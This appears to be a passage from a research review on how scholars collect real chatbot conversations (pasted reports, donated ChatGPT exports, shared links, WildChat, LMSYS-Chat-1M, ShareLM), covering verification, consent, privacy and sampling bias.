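Manual checks can miss conversations that respondents create just to fill a quota. Suppose a respondent needs five cases and can find only three. They ask ChatGPT for a name for a cat and a summary of the French Revolution, and paste in the results. Both replies come from the service they name, the format is correct, and the cases contain no repeats, harmful requests or personal details. A reviewer can see that the questions make sense and that the answers fit them, but cannot tell from the text whether the respondent asked them only to reach five cases.

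Reviewers are more likely to spot AI-generated text when answers are long and personal. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) surveyed people who use devices to speak for them. The researchers recognised some answers as AI-generated because the text was fluent and on topic but lacked the details of life with such a device. A twenty-word prompt has little room for such details, and many genuine prompts contain none.

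### Links, dates and exports as proof

Unlike pasted text, a share link shows that the conversation took place on the service and that the respondent did not rewrite it. However, a respondent can create and share a conversation within a minute, so a link alone doesn't show that the conversation came from ordinary use.

The date is more useful, because a conversation that began before the respondent first saw the study cannot have been staged for it. A later one may still be genuine, since people keep using chatbots after they join a study, but a strict researcher could accept only the earlier ones. The date has to come from the service because a respondent can type any date into a form, but many links do not include one. Among the five services in *ShareChat*, only ChatGPT and Grok gave a time for each turn, and the dataset has no creation dates for Claude.

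A complete export is the strongest of the three. ChatGPT's includes an identifier and a creation time for each conversation, so a researcher can look up a pasted chat, see when it happened, and see which chats came before and after it. Five unrelated questions typed in ten minutes by someone who otherwise uses ChatGPT once a week would look suspicious. However, a genuine chat may be missing because the respondent deleted it after copying it, and a determined cheat could edit the file.

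The practical objection is that anyone willing to hand over a full export doesn't need to paste anything, and people who would share five chats may refuse to share all of them. The comparison could instead run on the respondent's own computer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had participants run a script that removed names and email addresses before the upload. A similar script could search the export for each pasted prompt and send the researchers only the prompt's date, or a message that it found no match.

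With a small group, researchers can also ask people directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) collected chats from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers interviewed many of them in a separate study, and the interviews supported what the logs showed. Interviewing 712 respondents about several short questions each would take far too long, and few people would remember why they had asked for a birthday message.

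Any proof requirement will also exclude some honest people. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* asked 82 respondents for confirmation, such as a photograph of their device, and acknowledges that this may have excluded genuine users who could not or would not provide it. In a medical consent trial that UC Riverside (2026) describes, 2,637 online entries met the entry criteria, but the team could verify only 251 as legitimate and unique. Some of the other entries may have come from honest people who failed a check. Both studies were looking for false participants, but a staged conversation can come from a genuine user of the service.

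### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have measured how often people stage chatbot conversations for research. The closest direct check comes from *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), in which researchers paid 347 people for their TikTok viewing histories. The researchers compared the donations in pairs and found 31 duplicates or near-duplicates, which people had sent from different email addresses to get paid again. They also looked up the videos to check for invented histories. They could still find at least 70% of the videos in every donation, so they saw no evidence of fabrication.

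That test works because there is no video at an invented address. Looking up a chat would not show whether it was staged unless its date was also known, because staged chats exist on the service too.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues measured a related shortcut, using ChatGPT to help with paid studies on Prolific. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the start and finish times of 712,930 submissions. In 12,564 cases, the person had messaged ChatGPT while working on the study. A language model classified these exchanges by whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 submissions.

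ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used it for a submission at least once, but the most frequent 5% made 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same rate as for the rest. Of the submissions where the study's instructions visibly prohibited AI, 60 had a payment decision, and researchers approved all of them.

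Sehgal and colleagues found that people who dropped out before sharing their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as often as those who stayed. This is some evidence that cheats did not leave in large numbers, though people can use ChatGPT heavily without cheating. The researchers also had no record of conversations with other chatbots, which 76.5% of the 408 people used more than once a month.

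The 1% figure doesn't measure how common staging is, because it is an average across more than 127,000 studies and would barely change even if staging were common in the few that ask for old chats. The study also looked for ChatGPT's help with an answer, and a respondent can make up a prompt without help, especially if the form doesn't ask for the reply.

Two of the findings are still useful for checking pasted chats. More than half of the assisted submissions (55.1%) contained ChatGPT's answers to subjective or personal questions, so some people let a chatbot answer for them even when a study asks about themselves. AI help was also concentrated in certain participants. If staging is similarly concentrated, reviewers should read all of one person's cases together, because five tidy questions of similar length may look odd as a set even if each would pass alone. The approval rate is weaker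 evidence that checks fail, because a researcher may pay for a submission and later exclude it from the analysis.

### What a review gains and loses

The figures in this example are invented, since nobody knows how common staging is. Of 2,000 reports, 10% are staged. Reviewers catch half of the staged reports and wrongly reject 5% of the genuine ones.

| | Genuine | Staged | Total | Share staged |
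|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Rejected | 90 | 100 | 190 | 53% |
| Kept | 1,710 | 100 | 1,810 | 5.5% |

The review nearly halves the share of staged cases and loses 90 genuine ones, a small part of the genuine total. If reviewers lost these at random, the collection would be slightly smaller but otherwise no worse.

Wrong rejections of genuine prompts are unlikely to be random. Very short prompts give reviewers the least evidence, and unusual requests are more likely to look like jokes or mistakes. A reviewer could easily reject "I don't have peas and carrots", which one of Bassignana and colleagues' respondents submitted. Suppose a collection contains 1,800 genuine prompts, of which 300 are terse or unusual, and 200 staged prompts, all conventional. The true share of terse or unusual prompts is 300 out of 1,800, or 16.7%. Without any review, a researcher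 would find 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. If reviewers remove 100 staged prompts but also reject 90 of the terse or unusual genuine ones, the figure falls to 210 out of 1,810, or 11.6%. The review halves the number of staged prompts but makes the estimate less accurate.

Removing suspected cases also discards more genuine reports for each staged one when staging is rare. If only 2% of the 2,000 reports were staged, the same reviewers would remove 20 staged cases and 98 genuine ones. Researchers could estimate how common staging is by asking a random sample of respondents, including some whose cases the reviewers rejected, for dated links or an export to check against their report. Until then, it is safer to keep doubtful cases in the dataset and label them, so that others can run their analysis with and without them.

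## Donated exports of complete chat histories

Researchers who can check a pasted conversation against the user's export may find it simpler to ask for the export itself. They then get every conversation still in the account, with dates, instead of a few that the user chose to copy. Donating an export takes users more effort and puts more of their privacy at risk, since the file can hold three years of questions about their health, work and family.

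### From request to upload

The GDPR sets out the right to a copy of one's personal data in Article 15, and many large services meet this obligation with a built-in export. With ChatGPT, a donation usually goes like this:

1. The researchers explain the study, ask for consent and check that the user qualifies.
2. The user requests an export under "Data controls" in ChatGPT's settings, or files a request through OpenAI's Privacy Portal.
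3. OpenAI sends an email or text message when the file is ready. If the user made the request in the settings, the download link expires after 24 hours.
4. Software, ideally on the user's own computer, picks out the files that the study needs and removes names, email addresses and phone numbers.
5. The user looks through the result and uploads it to the study's website.
6. The user answers a survey and receives payment.

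The second and third steps follow OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. Studies differ most on the fourth. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed identifying details from the histories of 36 American undergraduates after the upload, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had donors run a script to remove them before uploading. Removing details on the user's machine is safer because the researchers never hold them, but the team cannot see what the script missed.

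Studies lose participants during the wait between requesting an export and receiving it. Niek de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, describes a study at Utrecht University that began in October 2024, when the file usually arrived within minutes. Fifteen humanities students could finish in one session of 30 to 60 minutes, helped by a research assistant, and received a €15 gift card at the end. OpenAI now warns that an export can take up to seven days. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked online participants to come back a day or more later, once they had the file, and 87 of the 139 who qualified never completed the study. The wait is probably not the only reason, since some of them may have had second thoughts about uploading their chats.

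### What the file contains and omits

According to Karnam and colleagues, the ChatGPT archive contains the user's profile details, all saved conversations, a list of those the user has shared, the replies the user has rated, and files such as PDFs and images. Each conversation has identifiers, creation times and the name of the model, which the URS questionnaire could not reliably establish.

The archive also contains some of the notes, or "memories", that ChatGPT stores about its user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found memories from 1,058 conversations in the histories of 65 of its 80 donors. Evaluators could use these notes to judge whether an answer suited the person who received it.

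Exports do not include deleted chats, and OpenAI warns that an export cannot restore them. A user can therefore delete an embarrassing conversation before requesting the file, and researchers would probably see no trace of it. OpenAI's export instructions do not mention temporary chats, which are kept out of the user's history. Researchers should assume that these are missing too and ask donors how often they use them. Both gaps probably affect conversations about private subjects most, since people have more reason to delete or hide them.

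Donated exports also miss much use at work, because users of ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces cannot export their own data. In Edu workspaces, whether users can export depends on the settings. Someone who moves a personal account into one of these workspaces may also lose the ability to export their earlier conversations.

An export also covers only conversations up to the day the user requests it. Ammari and colleagues wanted to know which students would stop using ChatGPT, but they acknowledge that a student who kept using it after the export would count as having stopped.

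Export formats also change. Older ChatGPT archives included a file called chat.html for reading the conversations, but newer ones have a searchable viewer instead. Zhao and colleagues caution that the contents and naming of any service's export can change from year to year, so researchers have to keep updating the software that reads it.

### InVivoGPT

Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific between July 2025 and January 2026 for their collection, InVivoGPT. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and they uploaded their files to a website built for the study. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations, which every donor had to provide, and $2 for a survey. Donors could also earn $3 for their other files, $1 for the list of shared conversations and $1 for their ratings of replies, for a maximum of $12.

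The 300 donors supplied 138,231 conversations containing 825,672 turns, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. Donors averaged 461 conversations each, with a standard deviation of 531, so a minority of very heavy users account for much of the material. Men made up 61% of the group, 83% were under 45, and only four people were 65 or older. About 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus.

Half of the 300 donors lived in the United States, and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Karnam and colleagues describe all of them as exercising their GDPR rights, but that law does not normally cover people in the United States dealing with an American company. The American donors' exports depended on OpenAI's decision to offer the export everywhere, which it could reverse.

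Karnam and colleagues will not share the histories with third parties and will delete them within three years of the project's end. This protects the donors, but other researchers can't check the results against the conversations, as they can with URS or WildChat.

Karnam and colleagues compared InVivoGPT with WildChat to show what complete histories add. Only 837 of WildChat's 2.6 million users met InVivoGPT's entry rule, and the researchers randomly sampled 300 of them.

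| Group | People | Conversations | Turns | Turns per conversation | Average days active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in WildChat | 2.6 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million | 1.7 | 2 |
| Heavy WildChat users | 300 | 125,495 | 327,597 | 2.6 | 333 |
| InVivoGPT donors | 300 | 138,231 | 825,672 | 6.0 | 714 |

The two groups of 300 had similar numbers of conversations, but the ChatGPT donors' conversations were more than twice as long. Being recorded may explain part of the gap, since the donors wrote nearly everything before they had heard of the study.

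Other explanations are at least as plausible. Some of the heavy WildChat users are probably scripts, and a script that sends one prompt at a time would lower the average. People also return to old ChatGPT conversations. InVivoGPT's lasted 16.6 hours on average, too long for one sitting, compared with 0.4 hours for the heavy WildChat users. The comparison is good evidence that WildChat underrepresents long conversations, but it can't isolate the effect of being recorded.

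### How the entry rule excludes light users

InVivoGPT required participants to have at least 100 conversations, which would take someone who starts one ChatGPT conversation a week almost two years. The 36 students whose histories Ammari and colleagues collected averaged 45 each, so a typical student in that group would not have qualified.

Requiring a minimum number of conversations makes figures such as "half of users have done this" much less reliable than figures for the mix of topics across all conversations. Suppose that 60 of 100 users have 20 conversations each and the other 40 have 400 each. A minimum of 100 conversations excludes 60% of the users but only 7% of the conversations, so the overall mix of topics would barely change. If 6 of the light users and 20 of the heavy users have ever asked about their health, the true share is 26%, but the study would find 20 out of 40, or 50%.

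The rule suits a study of how people's use changes over time. It also makes cheating harder, because a respondent who could invent five prompts in ten minutes cannot produce 90 days of activity after seeing an advertisement for the study. Other researchers chose lower thresholds. Cheng and colleagues required more than 50 conversations and regular use for personal matters, and *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* drew on donors who had used ChatGPT at least weekly for a month or more.

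### Keeping the text away from researchers

Researchers don't always need to read the conversations. The table compares five designs by what the research team receives and which outside companies process the text.

| Design | What the researchers receive | Outside companies that process the text |
|---|---|---|
| InVivoGPT | Full conversations | OpenAI, whose model labels them |
| Port, as used at Utrecht | Conversations that the user has reviewed | None during the donation |
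| *LLMs as Oracles* | Labels, timestamps and totals | Google, whose model assigns the labels |
| AI-Wrapped | An analysis of each user's year | OpenAI, whose model writes it |
| GPTFootprint | A count of prompts | Google, which hosts the notebook |

Port is a general tool for data donation that grew out of the framework by Boeschoten and colleagues. It runs in the user's browser, extracts only the data the researchers asked for and displays it in a searchable table. No data leaves the computer until the user presses a button to share it. De Schipper points out that people would otherwise have to hand over a raw data file they may not understand.

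*GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of the environmental cost of chatbots, needed only the number of prompts each person had sent. Participants loaded their export into an online notebook, ran a few lines of code and reported the result. According to the instructions, the file was "saved locally" and nobody else would have access to it. "Saved locally" was not quite accurate, because the notebook was on Google Colab, which normally runs on Google's computers.

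Cheng and colleagues needed to know what people were asking for, so counting messages was not enough. Their tool read each export in the donor's browser and sent the text to Google's Gemini model, which sorted the messages into categories. The donor then downloaded a file containing the labels but no conversation text, and could inspect it before uploading it to the researchers. The team analysed 140,834 messages from 52 people this way.

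The drawback is that nobody can correct the labels later. Cheng and colleagues tested their classifier on 219 messages that they could read, and two human annotators agreed with it 72% and 74% of the time. They could not repeat the test on the donated messages, so nobody can tell whether the classifier handled private chats worse than the test messages.

Zhao and colleagues built a system, CANDOR, for studies that need the text of messages. They compare it with Dona, a tool for messaging apps that passes on only the times and lengths of messages. These data can show whether one person does most of the talking, but not whether a message is supportive or hostile. CANDOR removes identifying details, then keeps the text in protected storage with controlled access. Users choose which services, kinds of data and periods to include.

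A complete export prevents donors from choosing which conversations to submit, but letting them exclude a date range brings back some of that choice. They could, for example, leave out the months of a breakdown or a lawsuit. Respect for donors probably requires some such control. Researchers could at least record how much each person removed, which would show the size of the gap without revealing its contents.

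Researchers who keep the text must also protect it for years. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of complete ChatGPT histories, listed a breach of confidentiality as the main risk. The researchers also edited the prompts they quoted, for example by removing mentions of places that might show where someone lived. Ammari and colleagues kept no record linking a history to the student who gave it, which makes a leak less harmful but presumably also prevents them from finding and deleting a history if a student changes their mind.

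### Paying donors with a report

Donors can also receive something other than money. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) offered each person an illustrated summary of their year with chatbots, modelled on the one Spotify sends its listeners. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 82 American adults uploaded ChatGPT or Claude histories containing 48,495 conversations from 2025. They could first delete anything they liked. Software then replaced names, places, organisations, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, and an OpenAI model wrote the summary under an agreement that OpenAI would not retain the data. The researchers kept only the analysis.

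The report listed each person's main topics, "red flags" and "green flags", and described how they talked to the chatbot. Participants called it accurate and said they felt "seen". Many people would probably find such a report more appealing than $5, and a researcher can offer it to thousands at little cost.

However, a report that people enjoy reading is not necessarily a good measurement. The model was instructed to be witty and "slightly ruthless", and it gave every participant exactly three red flags, whether or not their history contained three things to worry about. Fang and colleagues found that 73.2% of participants had a flag for relying too much on AI to manage their emotions and work, but because everyone received three flags, that figure can't be read as the share of people who have the problem. They accept that the format may encourage a stylised reading of the chats. It would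 be safer to measure first, with an option to find nothing, and then write the entertaining version from the results.

The summary may also affect who takes part, because people who hardly use chatbots have little reason to want one. The 82 participants averaged 591 conversations in the year, and only 11 had fewer than 100. The researchers advertised on social media. Of the participants, 72% were under 35 and 67% had at least a bachelor's degree.

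### How many people donate

Four studies, two of which appear above, give enough detail to calculate a donation rate. For the third, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed adult Character.AI users in the United States and collected chat histories from some of them. For the fourth, a Delft University of Technology thesis titled *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) ran a short survey and invited respondents to add their ChatGPT export.

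| Study | People who could have donated | Donors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | 2,884 established weekly users of ChatGPT | 767 | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 surveyed users of Character.AI | 237 | 21% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 139 users of ChatGPT or Claude who passed the screening | 52 | 37% |
| Voncken | 93 survey respondents | 24 | 26% |

In each study, most of the people who could have donated did not. The donation rates are close to the 27% that Zhao and colleagues' figures imply for Facebook data, but they do not measure exactly the same thing. Cheng and colleagues' rate is a share of the people who had passed a screening survey, which 932 people had begun. The rates from the two smallest studies are also imprecise, since chance alone could easily move them by eight or nine percentage points in either direction.

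A low donation rate is a problem only if donors differ from everyone else in ways that matter to the study. Sehgal and colleagues could check for such differences at a second stage, when they asked their 767 donors for their Prolific records as well. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations per day, compared with 0.259 for the 342 who did not. Both groups had a median of 1.18 prompts per day, and they differed little in age, gender, ethnicity and country.

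This is reassuring only about the second request, because everyone in the comparison had already donated a chat history. The 2,117 eligible people who never donated might have had more to hide, but they left no logs to compare.

Zhang and colleagues could compare donors with non-donors because all 1,131 participants had answered the survey. The donors had used Character.AI for longer, disclosed more to their chatbots and were more often single. These differences matter in a study of companionship and well-being. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which models who agrees to take part and adjusts the results accordingly. Its reliability depends on how accurately it models why people agree.

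Asking a few questions before requesting the donation, as in the Character.AI study, takes little effort and shows at least some of the ways in which donors are unusual. Karnam and colleagues gave their survey after the donation, so it provided no information about people who refused. Ammari and colleagues collected no personal characteristics at all.

### Willingness to share chats

People agree far more readily to small requests. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, had Swiss residents question a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives and then asked them to donate the anonymised conversation for training an open-source model. Of the 205 participants, 91.7% agreed. Some saw a label, modelled on food nutrition labels, that summarised how the data would be used, and some could set limits on its use. Neither the label nor the option to set limits made a detectable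 difference to the agreement rate, which had little room to rise. But people who could set limits did so, which suggests that some who agreed without that option would also have wanted restrictions.

The contrast with the table above is unsurprising. The Swiss participants had one conversation for the study, on a known subject, and could donate it on the spot. An export covers years of conversations, including subjects the user may have forgotten. The 91.7% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would donate a complete history, even to the same researchers.

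Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each person also judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their chats. Asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing personal information all made the sharing seem more appropriate. The type of recipient (university, hospital or technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference.

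If this holds for real decisions, researchers should focus on safeguards rather than rely on their university's reputation. In the Facebook study, however, people who trusted researchers were more likely to complete a donation. I would give more weight to what people did than to how they rated hypothetical cases, though one study of another service isn't conclusive.

Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, tested safeguards in more detail. They showed 157 people descriptions of studies in which participants would talk to a chatbot. People were more willing to join if the study included anonymisation and explicit consent, and less willing if the data would be stored longer or shared more widely. Unexpectedly, they were also more willing if the data would be used to train models. The choices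 were again hypothetical, and they concerned new conversations rather than existing ones.

General safeguards may not address a particular donor's fears. Some people who tried AI-Wrapped worried about being judged, even though the researchers would keep only an analysis. Students may worry that their chats will reveal cheating, so Utrecht University signed an assurance that it would never compel the researchers to hand over data for fraud or plagiarism cases. Without it, the students who relied most heavily on ChatGPT for their essays would have had the most reason not to donate.

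### One service at a time

A donated history is complete only for one account on one service, and most of the donors in Sehgal et al. also used other chatbots. Cheng et al. and Fang et al. accepted both ChatGPT and Claude histories, and a University of Sydney project invites people to donate chats from a wide range of AI tools.

Chat histories can also come from commercial panels. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* used conversations from Measure Protocol, a company that pays people for their data and lets them choose whether to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. The company gave the researchers the conversations without direct identifiers. Only about 4% of the conversations on finance and 3% of those on health came from Gemini. The panel's members may have used Gemini less, or fewer of them may have contributed their Gemini histories, but the published counts don't show which.

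A study that collects from only one service can miss conversations very different from those it finds. The Character.AI histories contain 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions, or about 100 messages per session, while InVivoGPT's conversations average six turns, or about 12 messages. A researcher who had only ChatGPT exports would conclude that conversations of 100 messages are rare, although that is the average length on Character.AI.

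Combining separate studies of separate services would not fully solve this, because donors may differ from other users in different ways on each service. Zhao and colleagues cite a comparison of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in which donation rates and the characteristics that predicted donation both varied by platform. Asking each person for their histories from every service avoids that problem, but some people drop out at each request. Sehgal and colleagues asked for only two files, the second of which contained no chats, and 425 of the 2,884 eligible people (15%) supplied both.

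## Shared links, browser extensions and free chat services

When researchers ask people for their chat histories, most people drop out before sharing them. Researchers can instead collect conversations that users have already made public, or run a chat site or browser extension whose users agree to recording before they type anything. These methods can produce far more conversations than questionnaires or donations do, but researchers usually know much less about who wrote them.

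### From ShareGPT to ShareChat

ShareGPT was an early browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public web page when the user pressed a button. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that it collected more than 400,000 conversations. About 90,000 of them became a public dataset before ShareGPT closed the interface for downloading them. The developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on ShareGPT conversations. The dataset was less useful for studying users because it covered only one service and 92% of its turns were in English, according to *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024).

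ChatGPT and its competitors later added their own share links. In December 2025 a team at Indiana University released *ShareChat*, which contains 142,808 conversations totaling 660,293 turns from five services, dating from April 2023 to October 2025. The team searched the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, for addresses that matched each service's pattern for shared chats. An automated browser then opened the pages and copied the conversations, clicking to reveal hidden parts.

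| Service | Conversations | Turns per conversation | Kept besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 5.3 | Time of each turn, model version |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.4 | Sources, view and share counts |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.7 | Sources, reasoning traces, time of each turn, model version |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.9 | Model version |
| Claude | 946 | 4.5 | Reasoning traces, code files, analysis steps |

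Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps some models write out before they answer. Older collections usually kept only the prompts and replies. Preserving the sources as well allowed the Indiana team to show that Grok referred to posts on the social network X more than three times as often as to Wikipedia (40,624 references against 12,507).

The sources are incomplete, though. The Indiana team describes Perplexity as a service that consistently cites sources, yet only 49% of its conversations in the dataset include any. Some answers may have had no sources, or the automated browser may have missed them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, found a similar gap when they combined ShareChat with WildChat. Of the answers they analysed, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Neither collection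 shows whether a user clicked on a source, so researchers can see when people question an answer in the chat but not when they check it elsewhere.

### Who shares, and what they share

ShareChat has no information about users' ages, occupations or countries, but the mix of languages suggests that people who share their conversations are not typical users. English accounts for 61.8% of the conversations and Japanese for 18.0%, while no other language reaches 3%. Japanese speakers surely don't account for almost a fifth of all chatbot use. They may post links more often than others, or the Internet Archive may save more of the pages where they post them.

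People also seem to share their more presentable conversations. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of user turns as toxic in ShareChat and 0.16% in ShareGPT, compared with 6.05% in the first release of WildChat. Shared conversations are also longer, averaging 4.6 turns in ShareChat compared with 1.6 in the later WildChat release. But a few very long chats account for much of that difference, since the median in ShareChat is two turns.

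This choice of conversations affects any measure of how well a service performs. The Indiana team used a language model to judge whether each user got what they wanted, and it rated 88% of requests to Claude and 83% of requests to ChatGPT as fully met. If people tend to share answers they like, both figures are too high. The ranking is also doubtful, because users of one service may share their successes while users of another share amusing failures.

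Dull conversations are probably missing along with embarrassing ones. In *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019), participants decided which of their own social media posts to share with researchers, and refused 31% of the requests because they considered the post uninteresting. A chatbot user has even less reason to publish a conversation about converting inches to centimetres.

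Some shared chats were probably written for an audience from the start. Someone who posts a funny chat on X may have started it to make people laugh, and such a chat tells us little about how that person uses a language model in private.

### Whether a link amounts to consent

The Indiana team points out that users created the links voluntarily. The team did not bypass any login, an ethics board approved the study, and software removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details. It is still unclear what people thought they were agreeing to when they made a link.

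Events in 2025 suggest that many of them misunderstood. That summer, Fast Company found almost 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health (Windows Central, *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*). The users had created a link and then ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said that the option gave people too many opportunities to share things accidentally (Malwarebytes, *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google*, 2025). OpenAI withdrew it by 1 August. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, took the episode as an example of how hard it is to design privacy choices that people understand.

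Sharing a conversation on Grok involved no second step. Later in August, Fortune (2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, seemingly without the users' knowledge. The conversations included medical questions, business details and at least one password. A user might have pressed "share" only to send a chat to a friend or to their own email address. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports the same problem with Claude in July 2026 and puts the number of ChatGPT conversations exposed the year before at almost 100,000.

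A page removed from Google can still be available elsewhere. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* describes how a researcher found shared conversations on the Internet Archive, where the Indiana team also looked for its links. Some of the people in ShareChat may therefore never have meant to publish their conversations. Users who posted their link on a public forum have a much weaker claim to privacy than those who sent it to one person, but the dataset doesn't show who did which.

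Even people who know that something is public may not want researchers to have it. Participants in the 2019 study considered a third of their public social media data inappropriate to share with researchers. That study did not cover chatbots, but the ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues also objected to sharing, especially without informed consent.

Data donation can involve a more explicit agreement. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella told their participants that they would never publish the raw conversations and that anyone could withdraw. Other academics can apply for a defined part of the data, but they must sign an agreement not to identify people or pass the text on. Nobody discussed such terms with the users whose chats are in ShareChat, and researchers can download those chats under a non-commercial licence that prohibits attempts to identify the users. Creating a link is reasonable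 evidence that someone was willing to let another person read a chat, but weak evidence that they agreed to a permanent research copy, which they cannot retract by deleting the link.

### WildChat: free access in exchange for logs

Zhao and colleagues' WildChat deals with consent much more directly. In April 2023 they opened two free chat services on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and demonstrations. One used GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, which otherwise required payment. Users did not need an account, but before the chat window opened they had to accept an agreement about collecting, using and sharing their data, and then confirm a second message that read "I agree that my data may be published or shared."

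The first release runs to May 2024 and contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, with the time, the model, the user's country and state, and browser details. The researchers replaced each IP address with a code, so others can group conversations that probably came from the same person without seeing the address. The later release runs to July 2025 and, as *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes, includes conversations with newer models such as GPT-4o and o1.

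Free access attracts some groups more than others. Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, accounted for 30% of WildChat's first release. Because of where they hosted the service, Zhao and colleagues expected many users to work in IT, and links on the discussion site Reddit brought in others. The researchers suspended the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 to save money, so WildChat contains only conversations with the weaker model for those months.

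Although many users came from the technology world, a classifier labelled only 6.7% of a sample of 1,000 conversations as coding and 61.9% as help with writing or creative writing. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from the first release and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Heavy users dominated this material. One of them spent hours and days revising a story about a time-travelling news editor called Meredith Lexington in more than 30 similar conversations.

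Anonymity probably explains part of this. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal information in chats, warns that WildChat's design may encourage people to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. Someone who already has a ChatGPT account can ask ordinary questions there and sensitive ones on a site with no login. Of the user turns that OpenAI's software flagged in WildChat, 88.5% were sexual. Narotica, a ready-made prompt for getting explicit stories out of ChatGPT, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

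This material is useful to safety researchers because it shows how people actually try to get around a model's restrictions. It's a poor basis for estimating how often people do so on ChatGPT, where they would have to log in.

### LMSYS-Chat-1M: conversations from a site for testing models

LMSYS-Chat-1M relies on a similar exchange, but its users come for a different reason. Its million conversations come from a Vicuna demo and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors can send one prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the dataset covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses and has little metadata.

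Many people visit such a site to find out which model is better. They may ask a riddle they already know the answer to, or repeat a question that another model got wrong. These conversations are real in that people use the service for their own purpose, but that purpose is testing. The average prompt is short, at 70 tokens compared with 296 in the first WildChat release, and the average conversation has two turns. Both figures are consistent with quick tests, but simple factual questions could produce the same pattern.

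Both collections also contain unusual clusters of conversations on particular subjects. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring large chat collections, reports many requests in WildChat for help writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A researcher who had only one of these datasets could easily mistake such a cluster for a common interest among chatbot users.

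### ShareLM: recording with a chance to withdraw

WildChat and Chatbot Arena record what people do on sites built or adapted for the purpose. ShareLM, the browser extension by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, records conversations on sites people already visit. It works with ChatGPT and two common types of chat page on Hugging Face, and other people can add support for more.

After installing the ShareLM extension and accepting the terms, the user gets a random identifier and doesn't have to register. A banner at the top of the page shows when ShareLM is recording and has a button to pause it. Each conversation stays on the user's own computer for 24 hours, during which the user can reread it, rate it with a thumbs up or down, or delete it before anyone else sees it. The user can also publish everything immediately. After the delay, the extension sends the remaining chats to a server, where software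 removes names, addresses and phone numbers. The team checks each new release by hand. Users may add their age, gender and country.

This design gives people more control than a share link or WildChat does. People agree in advance but can change their minds once they know what the conversation contains. They can still ask for a conversation to be deleted after a release, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues admit that somebody may already have downloaded a copy.

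The drawback is that users choose which conversations to submit, as they do with pasted reports. But they choose by removing chats rather than supplying them, so ordinary, forgettable conversations are more likely to be included.

There is little evidence on how people use these controls. Ten participants tried the extension and rated the installation 4.8 out of 5 on average, and half said they had rated or deleted conversations. Few people had installed it when the paper appeared. The ShareLM collection contains over 2.3 million conversations, but most come from existing datasets such as WildChat and Chatbot Arena, which the team put into a common format, so the total is not a count of chats donated through the extension.

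### ThoughtTrace: reasons and reactions

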